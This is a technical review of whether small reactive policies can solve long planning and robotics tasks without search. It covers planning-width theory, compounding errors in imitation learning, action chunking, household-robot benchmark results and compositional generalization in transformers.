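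These limits do rule out reactive policies in the sense used here if the bound on work per step is polynomial, since such a policy can't solve every panel. But the failure comes from the bound, and an agent that searches under the same bound fails too. The comparison seems to favour search only if the searcher is allowed far more time than the policy.

The results also describe what happens as problems grow without limit, so they don't give the size at which a particular network will fail. The 30-sensor policies in Ginsberg's count would fit on an ordinary chip. The combinatorial argument faces a further difficulty if no agent of practical size and speed can solve the hardest of these problems, because those problems then can't explain how capable agents complete long tasks. The tasks that agents do complete must have some structure that makes them easier, and a small policy may be able to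 use that structure as well as a search can.

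## Planning problems that small policies solve

Blockhead, which Chapman wrote in reply to Ginsberg, solves a harder version of the nine-block fruitcake problem. It copies any model stack of labelled blocks, and Chapman showed it working with 45 blocks, which have about 10^56 arrangements. A circuit of 152 gates makes all its decisions. Telling that many arrangements apart would take at least 187 yes-or-no sensors, and by Ginsberg's count a typical policy for 187 sensors needs more than 10^53 gates.

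### How Blockhead copies a stack

The circuit never receives the whole arrangement. A visual system keeps five markers, each of which points to one place in the scene. For each marker, the circuit learns only whether it is on a block, on the table or in empty space, what label the block has, and whether another marker is in the same place. The circuit can move one marker onto another, walk a marker a set distance, jump it to the next object in some direction, or have the visual system find a point of a certain kind and mark it. Its only physical action is to put a block somewhere. It then works as follows:

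1. Put the model marker on any block. Walk it down to the block that rests on the table, then jump it to the right until there is nothing further. It is now at the bottom of the rightmost stack, which is the one to copy.
2. Read the label there, find a block with the same label, and put the target marker on it.
3. Send the top marker up from the target to the top of its stack. If the top and target markers are in different places, something is lying on the target, so move the top block to the spot that the table marker holds. Repeat until the target is clear.
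4. Put the target on the copy, and move the copy marker onto it.
5. Walk the model marker up one block. If it is in empty space, the copy is finished. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

The markers are Blockhead's memory. The same scene can call for different moves depending on how much of the stack the robot has copied, and the model and copy markers record that. Blockhead can ignore almost everything else about the arrangement. When the robot digs out a block, for example, it doesn't matter which blocks are on top, because they all go on the table. Adding blocks increases the number of steps Blockhead takes, but not the number of gates it needs. Chapman argued that the problem had looked hard only because planners describe the position of every block, and so distinguish a vast number of situations that call for the same action.

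Ginsberg had complained that Nilsson's special sensors solved much of the problem, and the same could be said of a visual system that finds an "e" anywhere in the scene in one operation. Chapman replied that these operations, apart from reading letters, aren't specific to block stacking and have counterparts in human vision. But Blockhead read the positions of the blocks directly from the simulation instead of processing images, so the count of 152 gates excludes the computation needed for vision.

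Chapman also designed the whole program by hand, so it proves that a small policy exists, but not that training would find one. He acknowledged that Pengi, the video-game program with the same architecture, worked in only one domain, didn't improve with practice, and was "blind in the face of certain sorts of novel situations". He attributed these limits to Pengi rather than to the general approach, and hoped that learning skills from practice would address all three.

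### Working backward from the goal

Copying a stack is easy partly because the robot can take the blocks in a fixed order and never has to undo finished work. *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?* (Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues, 2023) uses this kind of property to measure how large a policy has to be.

Here, a state is a list of facts, such as "A is on B", and the goal is a single fact. Suppose C is on A, A is on B, and the goal is for B to have nothing on it. Backward search first finds the last action of the plan, lifting A off B. That action requires that A is on B, nothing is on A, and the robot's hand is empty. These conditions become the new goals, and the search continues backward until all its goals already hold. Backward search can also build Nilsson's teleo-reactive programs. The set of goals can keep growing during the search, and the worst-case running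 time is exponential in the number of possible facts.

A faster version puts the conditions in order and achieves them one at a time. To clear A, the robot has to pick up C, which fills its hand, so emptying the hand first would be pointless. Once A is clear, the robot must keep it clear while it empties its hand, or it might put C straight back. The regression width of a problem is the largest number of facts that need protecting in this way. In Blocks World, the standard name for these stacking problems, the width is 1 however many blocks there are. In Logistics, where vehicles deliver packages, it is 0. For example, a truck has to be where a package is to load it, but driving there doesn't disturb the package, so no fact needs protecting.

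With N possible facts and a regression width of k, the ordered search takes time proportional to about N^(k+1), apart from further polynomial factors. This result requires that any shortest plan for the first few subgoals can be extended into a shortest plan for all of them.

### Breadth and depth

Mao and colleagues then ask how large a neural network must be to do the same job. Their relational networks represent objects as points and facts as links between them, and use the same parameters for every object, so one network accepts any number of objects. A network's depth is its number of layers, and its breadth is the largest number of objects that one internal feature can describe together. With 50 objects, a network of breadth 2 computes features for 2,500 pairs, while one of breadth 4 computes them for about six million groups of four.

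Mao and colleagues give three ways to build a policy from such a network. In the table, T is the length of the shortest plan, k is the regression width, and β is the largest number of objects in any one fact ("A is on B" has two).

| What the network computes | Depth grows with | Breadth |
|---|---|---|
| Backward search over sets of goals | T | β × size of the largest set |
| Search over ordered subgoals | T | β × (k + 1) |
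| A direct rule for the next subgoal | Levels of subgoals | β, or more if the rule needs it |

The direct rule takes a state and a goal and returns one action, with one order for achieving its conditions. Such a rule is easy to write for Blocks World. To clear block A when block B is on it, the rule first clears B, then empties the hand, then lifts B off A. A plan can have far fewer levels of subgoals than steps. If each subgoal leads to two more that need work, a plan of a million steps has only about twenty levels.

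This gives three classes of problem. In the easiest, neither breadth nor depth grows with the number of objects. Gripper, in which a robot carries balls between rooms, is in this class if the goal concerns one ball, because the robot can go directly from any room to any other. In Blocks World, Logistics and two other standard domains, the breadth stays constant but the depth grows. In Blocks World, for instance, it grows with the number of blocks on top of the one to clear. In the hardest class, which includes the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the breadth grows as well. If several boxes block the way in Sokoban, no simple rule gives the order in which to move them.

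Tight resource limits cause similar trouble. If a robot has room for only three tools, it has to choose them for the whole job, and a rule that looks at one subgoal at a time can easily pick the wrong ones. Mao and colleagues say that a small policy may not exist in such cases, but their theorems don't prove this, because they give network sizes that are sufficient without ruling out smaller ones. The analysis also covers only goals of one fact. With several goals, a robot can usually no longer find a shortest plan by handling them in order, although in Logistics and Gripper it can still reach them all one at a time if a longer plan is acceptable.

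### Networks with too few layers

The theory predicts that a network with too few layers will fail on larger problems even if it does well on small ones. Mao and colleagues tested this by training networks on problems with about ten objects and then running them on problems with up to fifty.

In the Assembly3 task, the robot selects an object of type A, then a B that matches the A, then a C that matches the B. When it chooses the A, it has to consider whether a matching B also has a matching C. That second match is two links away from the A, so the policy network should need two layers. In a version of Logistics, a truck must travel between cities joined mostly by one-way roads, so a wrong turn may be impossible to undo.

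| Task | Layers | Success with 10 objects | With 30 | With 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly3 | 1 | 20% | 2% | 0% |
| Assembly3 | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Logistics | 3 | 100% | 30% | 23% |
| Logistics | 3, 7 and 11 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With ten cities, both Logistics networks have three layers and perform perfectly. With fifty cities, only the network whose depth grows with the map still does. Information moves one road per layer, so a three-layer network can't take account of a destination ten roads away. In Blocks World, a network fixed at three layers always cleared the chosen block, but with fifty blocks it took about 16 moves on average, while a network with more layers took 3.5. The three-layer network could succeed without finding the right stack because a robot that keeps putting blocks on the table will eventually clear any block.

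These results count against the premise that stored responses yield only what training put there. The networks were trained on small maps, and the deeper one found routes through maps five times as large. But it isn't clear whether it searched to find them. The first two constructions in the table of breadth and depth are searches written out in layers. In the backward search, each layer holds every set of goals that lies one step further back from the final goal. Such a network generates many candidates before it chooses an action, even though it has no separate search program. The direct rule follows a single chain of subgoals without comparing alternatives. Mao and colleagues trained their networks instead of building them from these constructions, and a success rate of 100 percent is compatible with either searching or following the direct rule.

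The deeper network also does more computation per step on a larger map, with no fixed bound. It counts as a reactive policy only if the bound can grow with the size of the problem.

### A few rules for a whole domain

Planning researchers call a policy general if it solves every problem in a domain, whatever the number of objects, the starting state or the goal. *Learning General Policies From Examples* (Bonet and Geffner, 2025) gives a general policy with two rules for clearing a chosen block. The two state features it uses are whether the robot is holding a block and the number n of blocks above the chosen one.

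- If the hand is empty and n is above zero, pick up a block from above the chosen one.
- If the hand is full, put the block down somewhere that leaves n unchanged.

The first rule lowers n and neither rule raises it, so the robot must finish. If the second rule let the robot put the block anywhere, the robot could keep picking up the same block and putting it back forever. Four similar rules solve Gripper for any number of balls, even though a hundred balls can be arranged in two rooms in more than 10^30 ways.

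Bonet and Geffner's program learns such rules from plans. A planner solves small problems, and the program looks for a few features that separate the planner's moves from bad ones. If the rules get stuck or lead to a dead end, the program adds an example of what to do or avoid there and tries again. It found policies for 20 of 34 domains, and in 14 of these it generalized from a single plan.

They then tried 14 of the policies on much larger problems. In ten domains, the rules alone solved every problem. The policy for the full Blocks World had learned from problems with ten blocks and solved all 30 problems with 20 to 45 blocks, but it needed some help from a small local search. The lowest success rate was 42 percent, in a domain about making sandwiches.

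In three of the 14 domains without a policy, the program ran out of time. In the other eleven, some necessary action had no effect that the available features could express. Roughly speaking, most of those features could relate only two objects at a time. In Sokoban, the program found a policy for one box on a small grid, but this took nearly eight hours, and the policy needed 50 rules to solve eight problems. Bonet and Geffner call it highly overfitted. It is close to a lookup table, unlike the two-rule policy that works for any number of blocks.

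### Adding a small lookahead

Bonet and Geffner (2023), in *General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width*, try to explain why so many planning domains are easy. When the goal is a single fact, a very limited search called iterated width (IW) can solve many of them. In its simplest form, IW searches outward from the current state and keeps a new state only if it makes some fact true for the first time. It therefore keeps at most one state per fact, a tiny share of the possible states. Harder problems require tracking new pairs or larger groups of facts, and the group size a problem needs is its width. Bonet and Geffner link small width to the existence of general policies that give shortest plans. If this is right, the domains that suit a small policy overlap heavily with those that suit a small search.

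Aichmüller, Ståhlberg and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies*, compared the two on 900 problems in ten domains from a 2023 planning competition. One network estimated how many steps would remain to the goal after each available action and took the action with the fewest. Another used a variant of IW to list states reachable in several moves, scored those states, and committed to the best. Neither could backtrack, but both excluded moves to states they had already visited.

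The network without lookahead solved 519 problems, and the one with lookahead solved 668. LAMA, a well-known planner that searches much more extensively, solved 586. In Blocks World, the networks trained on at most 20 blocks and were tested on up to 488, which can be arranged in more than 10^1,100 ways. Even so, the network without lookahead solved 76 of the 90 problems, and the one with lookahead solved them all. This is impressive generalization by a reactive policy, but adding a search that took little compute still helped considerably.

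Policies that score every option are slow on the largest problems in the sandwich domain. The robot can have tens of millions of possible actions at a single step, and just listing them takes up to ten minutes.

Neither network did well on Sokoban, and neither solved any Floortile problems, in which robots paint a grid of tiles and can easily trap themselves. Aichmüller and colleagues suspected that Sokoban was too complex for a learned score to replace search, and that the networks could learn almost nothing useful from failed attempts at Floortile.

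### Rules that mark where search is needed

Later work supports the second diagnosis. *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space* (Drexler, Fritzsche and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write general policies as short lists of rules. The rules can store an object in a register, much as Blockhead keeps a marker on a block. An ordinary rule has to work for every object it might store, while a "choose" rule needs only one of the candidates to work. The program tries the candidates in turn and backtracks when one fails, so the choose rules show where a policy relies on search.

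For Floortile, the model wrote eleven rules, none of them a choose rule, that solved all 90 competition problems. So a small policy without search exists for this domain, but the networks had failed to learn it in training.

The table shows how many of the 90 problems each method solved in six of the domains. The LAMA figures come from Aichmüller and colleagues, and the methods had somewhat different time and memory limits.

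| Domain | Network alone | Network with lookahead | Written rules | LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks World | 76 | 90 | 90 | 57 |
| Spanner | 90 | 90 | 90 | 30 |
| Rovers | 27 | 67 | 90 | 78 |
| Childsnack (sandwiches) | 41 | 64 | 90 | 36 |
| Floortile | 0 | 0 | 90 | 15 |
| Sokoban | 14 | 13 | 40 (with search) | 44 |

Drexler and colleagues produced 43 policies for this and a second set of problems, 32 of them without choose rules. Those 32 solved all 810 of their problems in the first set and 676 of 690 in the second. All 14 failures were in one domain. Except in two domains that needed choose rules, the training problems had at most 65 objects, while some test problems had thousands.

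The other eleven policies all search, and they cover games such as Sokoban, Freecell and Peg Solitaire. In Peg Solitaire, each jump removes a peg, and a legal jump can make it impossible to remove the rest. The policy for this game has five rules, two of which choose a peg and a landing place. To exclude every such jump in advance, a rule would have to determine whether the resulting position was solvable, which is the original problem. The policies that search were also less successful. In the second set they solved 183 of 300 problems, slightly fewer than LAMA.

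Drexler and colleagues can explain part of this division. They accept only policies that provably can't run forever, and they prove that the length of any run is polynomial in the number of objects. If such a policy solved every solvable Freecell game without choose rules or search, running it would show in polynomial time whether a given game has a solution. That question is NP-complete, so the policy's existence would imply P = NP. This reasoning is close to that behind the control panel, but here a single policy has to handle problems of every size.

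The same theorem excludes the Tower of Hanoi, whose shortest solution grows exponentially with the number of discs. But a two-line rule solves the puzzle, so the exclusion comes from this rule language and its guarantee of short runs, and doesn't apply to small policies in general.

Whether a policy needs search can also depend on its features. When Drexler and colleagues removed the features that relate several objects at once, the model used "choose" rules in four domains that it had previously solved without search. A network or robot that seems to need search may only lack a good description of its situation, as Chapman argued about the fruitcake problem.

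Planning researchers designed these domains, and many have a regular structure that short rules can exploit, so they are not a random sample of long tasks. Each policy covers only one domain, with a fixed set of actions. *GADAR* (2026) aims for a single policy that also works in domains it wasn't trained on, which is a much stronger kind of generalization.

For now, someone has to produce a new policy when the rules change. In 30 of the 32 cases without choose rules, the language model's first proposal passed every test. The model had a description of the domain and reasoned at length before it answered, so it may have compared many possible rules. A robot with such a model could write its own policy when it enters a new domain. It would search for a policy once and follow it in every later problem in that domain, instead of searching for a new sequence of actions each time.

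## How errors accumulate over long sequences

Even where a small policy could solve a long task, a policy learned from examples will usually make occasional mistakes. A common objection to reactive policies is that these mistakes accumulate over a long task until failure is almost certain. If an agent chooses correctly 99 percent of the time, its mistakes are independent, and any mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing T steps is 0.99^T, which is 37 percent for 100 steps.

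| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

To keep the same chance of success on a task ten times as long, the agent needs an error rate about ten times lower. That is demanding, but much less so than you might expect from the exponential growth in possible sequences.

The calculation applies to any agent, however it chooses its actions. An agent that searches but still makes a fatal mistake once in a hundred steps also has a 37 percent chance of completing 100 steps. But the calculation assumes that the agent can never correct a mistake. Suppose the maze robot turns the wrong way once in a hundred moves but knows the way to the exit from every cell. Each mistake adds about two moves, so a route of 100 moves takes about 102.

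### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar states

After a mistake, a learned policy may fail to find the way from the cell it has reached. This is a particular problem in imitation learning. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains a policy to predict what an expert did in each state the expert visited. A good expert seldom makes mistakes, so the demonstrations seldom show how to recover from one. After one wrong action, the learner may be in a state unlike any in its training data, where it is more likely to make another mistake.

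Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, and the learner disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states the expert visits. The argument is short:

1. Until its first disagreement, the learner visits the same states as the expert would. The chance that it disagrees at some point in T steps is therefore at most εT.
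2. After that, its training guarantees nothing. In the worst case every remaining step costs 1, so one mistake can cost up to T.
3. The expected extra cost is therefore at most εT × T = εT².

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 100 lost steps. The task has only 100 steps, so the bound guarantees nothing for a policy that is 99 percent accurate on the expert's states. If mistakes are independent, equally likely at every step, and impossible to correct, the policy loses about 37 steps on average. If each mistake affected only one step, it would lose about εT, or 1.

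The bound is a worst case, but Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that some problems do show quadratic growth. A bound that grows more slowly and holds for every problem would therefore need further assumptions.

### Corrections on the learner's own states

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy is to collect the missing data. Their method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), works as follows:

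1. The expert performs the task, and the engineer trains a first policy on the recorded states and actions.
2. The learned policy performs the task, and the engineer records the states it reaches, including those it reaches by mistake.
3. The expert names the right action for each of those states.
4. The engineer adds these answers to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
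5. The engineer repeats steps 2 to 4 many times and keeps the policy that does best in validation.

In the early rounds, the expert can take some of the actions, because a poor first policy may reach states that a better one never would.

To see why this helps, let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. Suppose the expert first performs the whole task, then lets the learner do the first step, then the first two, and so on until the learner does everything. Each of these T changes gives the learner one more step where it can err. If the learner errs in a fraction ε of the states it reaches itself, the changes add at most uεT to the total cost.

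In the maze, a wrong turn adds about two moves, so u is 2. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 2 instead of 100. This improvement depends on the agent being able to recover from mistakes. If one wrongly set switch can make the rest of the task impossible, as on the control panel described earlier, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again quadratic in T.

The error rate in this bound is also measured on the learner's states instead of the expert's, and being right in 99 percent of the learner's states may be harder. Ross and colleagues guarantee only that, after enough rounds, DAgger will produce a policy that does nearly as well on its own states as the best available policy did on the data from all the rounds. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to uT.

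DAgger outperformed earlier methods in tests on two video games, Super Mario Bros. and the racing game Super Tux Kart. A person supplied the correct actions for the racing game, and a near-optimal planner supplied them for Mario. Search therefore helped to train the Mario policy, but the finished policy played without it.

### Guarantees that don't depend on length

DAgger needs an expert who can answer questions throughout training, which is often expensive. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that demonstrations alone can be enough, even for very long tasks. It analysed behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalizes a policy heavily for giving a low probability to the expert's actions. Developers already use this loss to train language models.

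Their proof counts whole episodes instead of steps. Let p be the chance that the learner disagrees with the expert at least once in an episode. If the total reward for an episode is at most R, the learner loses at most pR on average, even if one mistake forfeits the entire reward. The value of p is the same whether the learner or the expert is acting, because both visit the same states until they first disagree. The expert's demonstrations therefore provide direct evidence about p, with no extra penalty for the unfamiliar states that follow a mistake.

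Suppose there are N candidate policies, one of which is the expert's, and the expert always takes the same action in the same state. After n demonstrations, the learner's expected loss is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

8R ln(2N/δ)/n

The length of the task doesn't appear in this formula. With a million candidate policies, about 2,800 demonstrations are enough to guarantee, with 95 percent confidence, a loss of at most 5 percent of R, whether the task takes 100 steps or 100,000. If mistakes were independent and any one of them made the task fail, the longer task would need an error rate per step about a thousand times lower to keep the loss this low, but each demonstration of it would also contain a thousand times as many examples.

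The guarantee depends on three assumptions. First, the policy must use the same parameters throughout the task, as neural networks normally do. If it had a separate rule for each step, the logarithm of N would grow with the number of steps, and so would the loss. Second, the total reward must stay fixed. If the reward at each step can be as high as 1, then R is T, and the loss grows linearly with length. Third, one of the candidates must match the expert. If even the best candidate disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of states, the guarantee can include a term of RTε, which is quadratic in T when R is T.

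Foster and colleagues also proved that, for policies with shared parameters, no method that questions the expert can improve on this result in general. DAgger can still help in particular cases. In one example, the expert's first action follows a very complicated rule, but correcting a wrong first action is simple. A learner that can ask about its own mistakes needs to learn only the correction, so it avoids the rule that a learner relying on demonstrations has to learn.

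In the experiments, making the task longer didn't noticeably increase the loss for a simulated walking figure or for the Atari game Beamrider. It did increase the loss in a task where the policy had to close a sequence of open brackets in the right order. Unlike walking further, closing longer bracket sequences required a more complicated expert. Length therefore increased the loss mainly where it made the policy to be learned more complex, so the dispute is again about policy size.

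### Small errors in continuous actions

The proof of this result relies on the learner matching the expert exactly. A maze robot can go north just as the expert did, but a robot arm that should turn 31.4 degrees may turn 31.39 or 31.42. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that a learner's average error in such actions can shrink towards zero while its chance of matching the expert exactly does not improve. If the learner differs slightly from the expert in every episode, p is 1 and the bound of Foster and colleagues gives no guarantee.

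The outcome then depends on whether small errors shrink or grow during the task. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a system whose state is a single number, x, which the expert keeps at zero. Without a correction, each step multiplies x by either 1.1 or −1.1, for example. The learner can't tell which from the demonstrations because x is always zero in them.

A learner that assumes 1.1 will add a correction of −1.1x, which removes the error in one step if the assumption is right. If it is wrong, the correction pushes the same way as the system does, and the error grows by a factor of 2.2 per step. An error of one millionth would then reach a size of 1 after 18 steps. With no correction, the error grows by 10 percent per step in either case and takes 145 steps to reach that size. Any fixed multiple of x leaves the error growing in at least one of the two cases.

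The main theorem covers systems that look much safer, in which the effect of any disturbance dies away on its own and the expert's actions vary smoothly with the state. Even so, in some of these problems, the execution error of every smooth, deterministic policy learned from demonstrations alone grows over T steps as 1.05^T relative to its training error, up to a ceiling. Over 100 steps, that is a factor of about 130. If the system can be unstable, the error can grow as fast as 2^T, and no kind of policy learned only from the expert's demonstrations can prevent this.

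In the paper's simulations of the stable construction, a cloned policy's error on held-out demonstrations fell during training while its error in execution rose. Random actions did better than every learned policy tested, because the system settled when the policy did not interfere with it.

Foster and colleagues' results apply to learners that can match the expert exactly over a whole episode, so they don't contradict those of Simchowitz and colleagues, which apply to learners that can't. Rounding continuous actions to a fixed grid would make exact matches possible, but the rounding errors could then grow in the same way. The exponential results also describe worst cases. Foster and colleagues' walking figure had continuous actions, but its loss didn't grow with episode length. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that ordinary cloning works well if the expert's demonstrations are spread widely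 enough over nearby states. In principle, a learner that knows how the system responds to actions can also avoid the problem by rejecting any policy that would amplify errors.

The combinatorial argument is mostly about discrete choices, such as which door to open next, so the more favourable result is more relevant to it. A household robot faces both kinds of problem, because it must choose the right drawer and grip the handle accurately.

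### Action chunking

Many robot policies use action chunking, which means they predict a short series of actions from one observation and carry out several of them before looking again. In practice, this often reduces errors, even though the robot can't react to a slip until it next looks.

In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) explain this in terms of stability. For example, an error might shrink by 20 percent per step on its own, but double each time the policy observes the state and reacts wrongly. A policy that observes at every step then multiplies the error by 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 per step, and soon fails. One that observes every fourth step multiplies it by 2 × 0.8^4, or about 0.82, every four steps, so the error dies away. They prove that if the system is stable by itself and the chunks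 of actions are long enough, the total error in execution is at most a constant multiple of the error on the expert's states, whatever the length of the task. The chunks can be fairly short, but the robot has to carry them out, because predicting many actions and using only the first doesn't give the same guarantee.

On a difficult simulated tool-hanging task, executing slightly longer chunks greatly raised the success rate. But Zhang and colleagues warn that chunking is "not a silver bullet", because it depends on the stability of the system itself. Robot arms often get this stability from a fast low-level controller that pulls the arm back towards its commanded position. In Seo's analysis of such controllers, *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026), soft, heavily damped settings gave the tightest limits on the growth of errors, and stiff, lightly damped settings gave the loosest.

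For unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding small random pushes to some of the expert's demonstrations while recording the actions the expert intended. The data then include examples of returning from slightly wrong states. Unlike DAgger, this method requires only one round of data collection, before any training. On a simulated running robot, it did about as well as more elaborate methods with repeated rounds.

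Two papers complicate the case for action chunking. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) argues that making fewer decisions, the explanation engineers often give, can't be the whole reason chunking works. In theory, a policy that decides at every step but bases its action on an older state reduces the growth of errors by exactly as much. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) measures how errors spread from individual states and finds that clearly stable states are uncommon. It concludes that engineers should train recovery explicitly instead of expecting it to emerge from ordinary imitation.

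### Robots on long household tasks

The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) tests the practical limits of imitation. A simulated two-armed robot has to do 100 household tasks, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. Competitors receive 20,000 demonstrations in which people control the robot remotely. The average demonstration lasts 352 seconds, or about 10,500 recorded steps. The rules allow about 39,000 steps for the longest task.

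In 2025, when the challenge had 50 tasks, the winning policy completed 12.4 percent of its test runs, according to the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard*. In 2026, the second-placed system completed 41.2 percent on the larger set of tasks (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026, *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*). It learned from the demonstrations and didn't use a language-model agent to plan. At each decision, it predicts the next 32 actions, which cover about two seconds, and video of what the robot will see.

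Predicting the future in this way isn't necessarily search. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) distinguishes models that predict the future to reproduce behaviour from those that do so to compare the results of different actions. He et al. trained their model for the first purpose, but the system also generates several candidate chunks and combines them, so it is an imperfect example of a reactive policy.

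Some failures on long tasks come from the perceptual aliasing described earlier rather than from accumulated error. For example, a kitchen can look the same before and after the robot wipes a counter. He et al. therefore give the policy two earlier images and an estimate of how far the task has progressed.

Success rates on real robots also vary widely. *Foresight* (2026) reports results for several policies trained by imitation, shown here with results from the BEHAVIOR Challenge.

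| Test | Typical length | Full success |
|---|---|---|
| 50 simulated household tasks, 2025 winner | 397 seconds | 12.4% |
| 100 simulated household tasks, He and colleagues | 352 seconds | 41.2% |
| Real arm, precise task with Lego, *Foresight* | 1,150 steps | 8% |
| Real arm, arranging objects, two policies, *Foresight* | 1,190 steps | 22% and 65% |
| Real arm, picking up three toys, *Foresight* | 1,700 steps | 48% |

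The results suggest that particular difficult steps cause many of the failures and that length alone is a poor guide to success. If fatal mistakes were equally likely at every moment, a 41.2 percent success rate over 352 seconds would mean a risk of about 0.25 percent per second, but success rates across tasks don't fit that model. The Lego task was no longer than the arranging task but had a far lower success rate, and the longest of the real tasks had one of the higher rates. Robot Learning Collective's *winning behavior 1k challenge*, the 2025 winners' own account, describes some household tasks as almost solved, while the policy failed all ten trials of others.

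Most of the same team entered again in 2026 with a single policy for all 100 tasks. Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) report in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* that they had concluded their earlier policy was undertrained, so they mainly trained the new one for longer. On the 50 older tasks, the average score, which gives partial credit, rose from 0.260 to 0.371 despite a stricter time limit. This is evidence that the earlier score was not the limit for policies of this kind.

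The same paper contains the strongest evidence for deliberation. On 14 tasks, Larchenko and colleagues let an agent based on the language model GPT-6 Astra control the robot, and it scored 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the policy. They had picked those tasks because the agent did better on them in trials, so the gap overstates its general advantage. In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026), a system in which a language model made plans for learned policies to carry out completed 37 of 100 runs on five BEHAVIOR tasks, while a policy trained only by imitation completed 7. Neither comparison isolates the effect of search, because such an agent can also detect a missed grasp and try again.

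Across all 100 tasks, the advantage is much less clear. He and colleagues cite another agent, based on GPT-6 Astra, that succeeded in 37 percent of runs, with one run per task. It used more than 70 million tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) and over 400 minutes per task, including preparation. Their own system did slightly better while making more than two decisions per second. So an agent that reasons at length can complete particular tasks on which a policy fails, but imitation has so far reached a similar overall success rate with much less computation at run time, and more than half the runs fail with either approach.

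### Planners accumulate errors too

Errors also accumulate when a planner looks ahead with a learned model. The model predicts the state after the first action, then predicts the next state from that prediction, so an early error can make every later prediction wrong. Ross and colleagues cite Kääriäinen's example of a predictor that is wrong 1 percent of the time when it receives the correct previous item in a sequence. Over 100 items, the expected number of mistakes rises from one to about 29 if the predictor has to continue from its own outputs.

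Over ten items, the same formula gives only about half a mistake. A planner can therefore limit its errors by planning a short way ahead, taking one action, observing the real result and planning again. It then relies on feedback, just as a reactive policy does. It also needs a way to judge the states at the end of its short plans, and a learned estimate of their value can also be wrong.

Search has an advantage when the model is accurate, because a planner that knows the rules can work out how to recover from a state that no demonstration covered. A policy must already have learned a response that generalizes to that state. But engineers can also use a planner during training to find recoveries for the policy to learn, as with the Mario policy.

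None of the remedies in the theoretical results requires the agent to compare plans when it acts. DAgger and disturbed demonstrations supply examples of recovery, and chunking relies on the stability of the system. Search also can't supply information missing from the training data. Simchowitz and colleagues' result for unstable systems applies to any agent that has learned only from the expert's demonstrations, however it chooses actions, even if it uses the full history of the episode. This includes a planner whose model comes from the same demonstrations, so in the worst case its errors will also double at every step.

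## Whether learned skills recombine in new situations

The third premise of the combinatorial argument is that a stored mapping from situations to actions can produce only what training put there. Better demonstrations can make a policy reliable in states like those it has practised, but a long task may still require familiar actions in a new arrangement. A network that computes its actions might still handle that arrangement. Researchers have tested this by training networks on the parts of a task, or on some combinations of those parts, and then testing them on combinations left out of training.

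### Three kinds of generalization

Suppose the maze robot has learned the right move in 90 of the 100 cells. It may also move correctly in the other ten by interpolating between familiar cases, because the right move is often the same in neighbouring cells. In recombination, the robot has learned each part of a task but has never met the parts together, as in the earlier example of keys and guards. Other tasks require the robot to invent a new part. For example, a door might stay open only while something heavy rests on a plate, and a robot that has never moved an object has no skill to reuse.

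The combinatorial argument holds only if networks can't recombine what they have learned. Networks that can do this could handle a new sequence as long as its parts are familiar.

What counts as a part is to some extent a matter of choice. Pushing a box onto a plate is a new skill for the robot, but it consists of moves north, south, east and west, which the robot has made thousands of times. Researchers who test recombination therefore have to fix the list of parts in advance, which is why most of them use artificial tasks.

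### Counting skills instead of chains

A household robot with 20 skills, such as opening a drawer or wiping a surface, can chain five of them together in 20^5 = 3.2 million ways. If each chain took a minute, a person would need about six years to demonstrate every chain once. Demonstrating every chain of ten skills, also at a minute each, would take about 20 million years.

A policy that has learned each skill and when it applies doesn't need to store any of these chains. It wipes the counter when the counter is dirty and opens the drawer when the cloth has to go back. Each skill changes the state, and the new state determines which skill comes next. The policy has to learn only the 20 skills and a rule for choosing among them, however long the chain is.

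The saving shrinks if the right way to perform a skill depends on what came before. If it depends on the previous skill, as when wet hands need a different grip, there are 400 pairs to learn. If it depends on the previous two, there are 8,000 cases. If the last skill in a chain depends on all four before it, there are again 3.2 million.

*Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) gives the same kind of count for language models. It finds that a model that has learned the individual skills must also identify a task as a combination of them and match each skill to the right step.

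### Networks that carry out new chains

Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, trained small transformers to apply chains of five functions to a string of six symbols. Each function replaces every symbol with another according to a fixed table. There were 21 functions, four for each of the five positions in the chain and one that changes nothing. There are 3,125 possible chains if every function stays in its usual position, and 4,084,101 if functions can appear anywhere.

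When the network wrote out the string after each function, training on 30 to 100 chains was enough for almost perfect accuracy on all 3,125. Training on the functions one at a time wasn't enough, even though the network learned each one. Chains with functions outside their usual positions were harder. After training on about 100 of these, the network could compute some of the other four million, but its accuracy fell as more functions were out of place.

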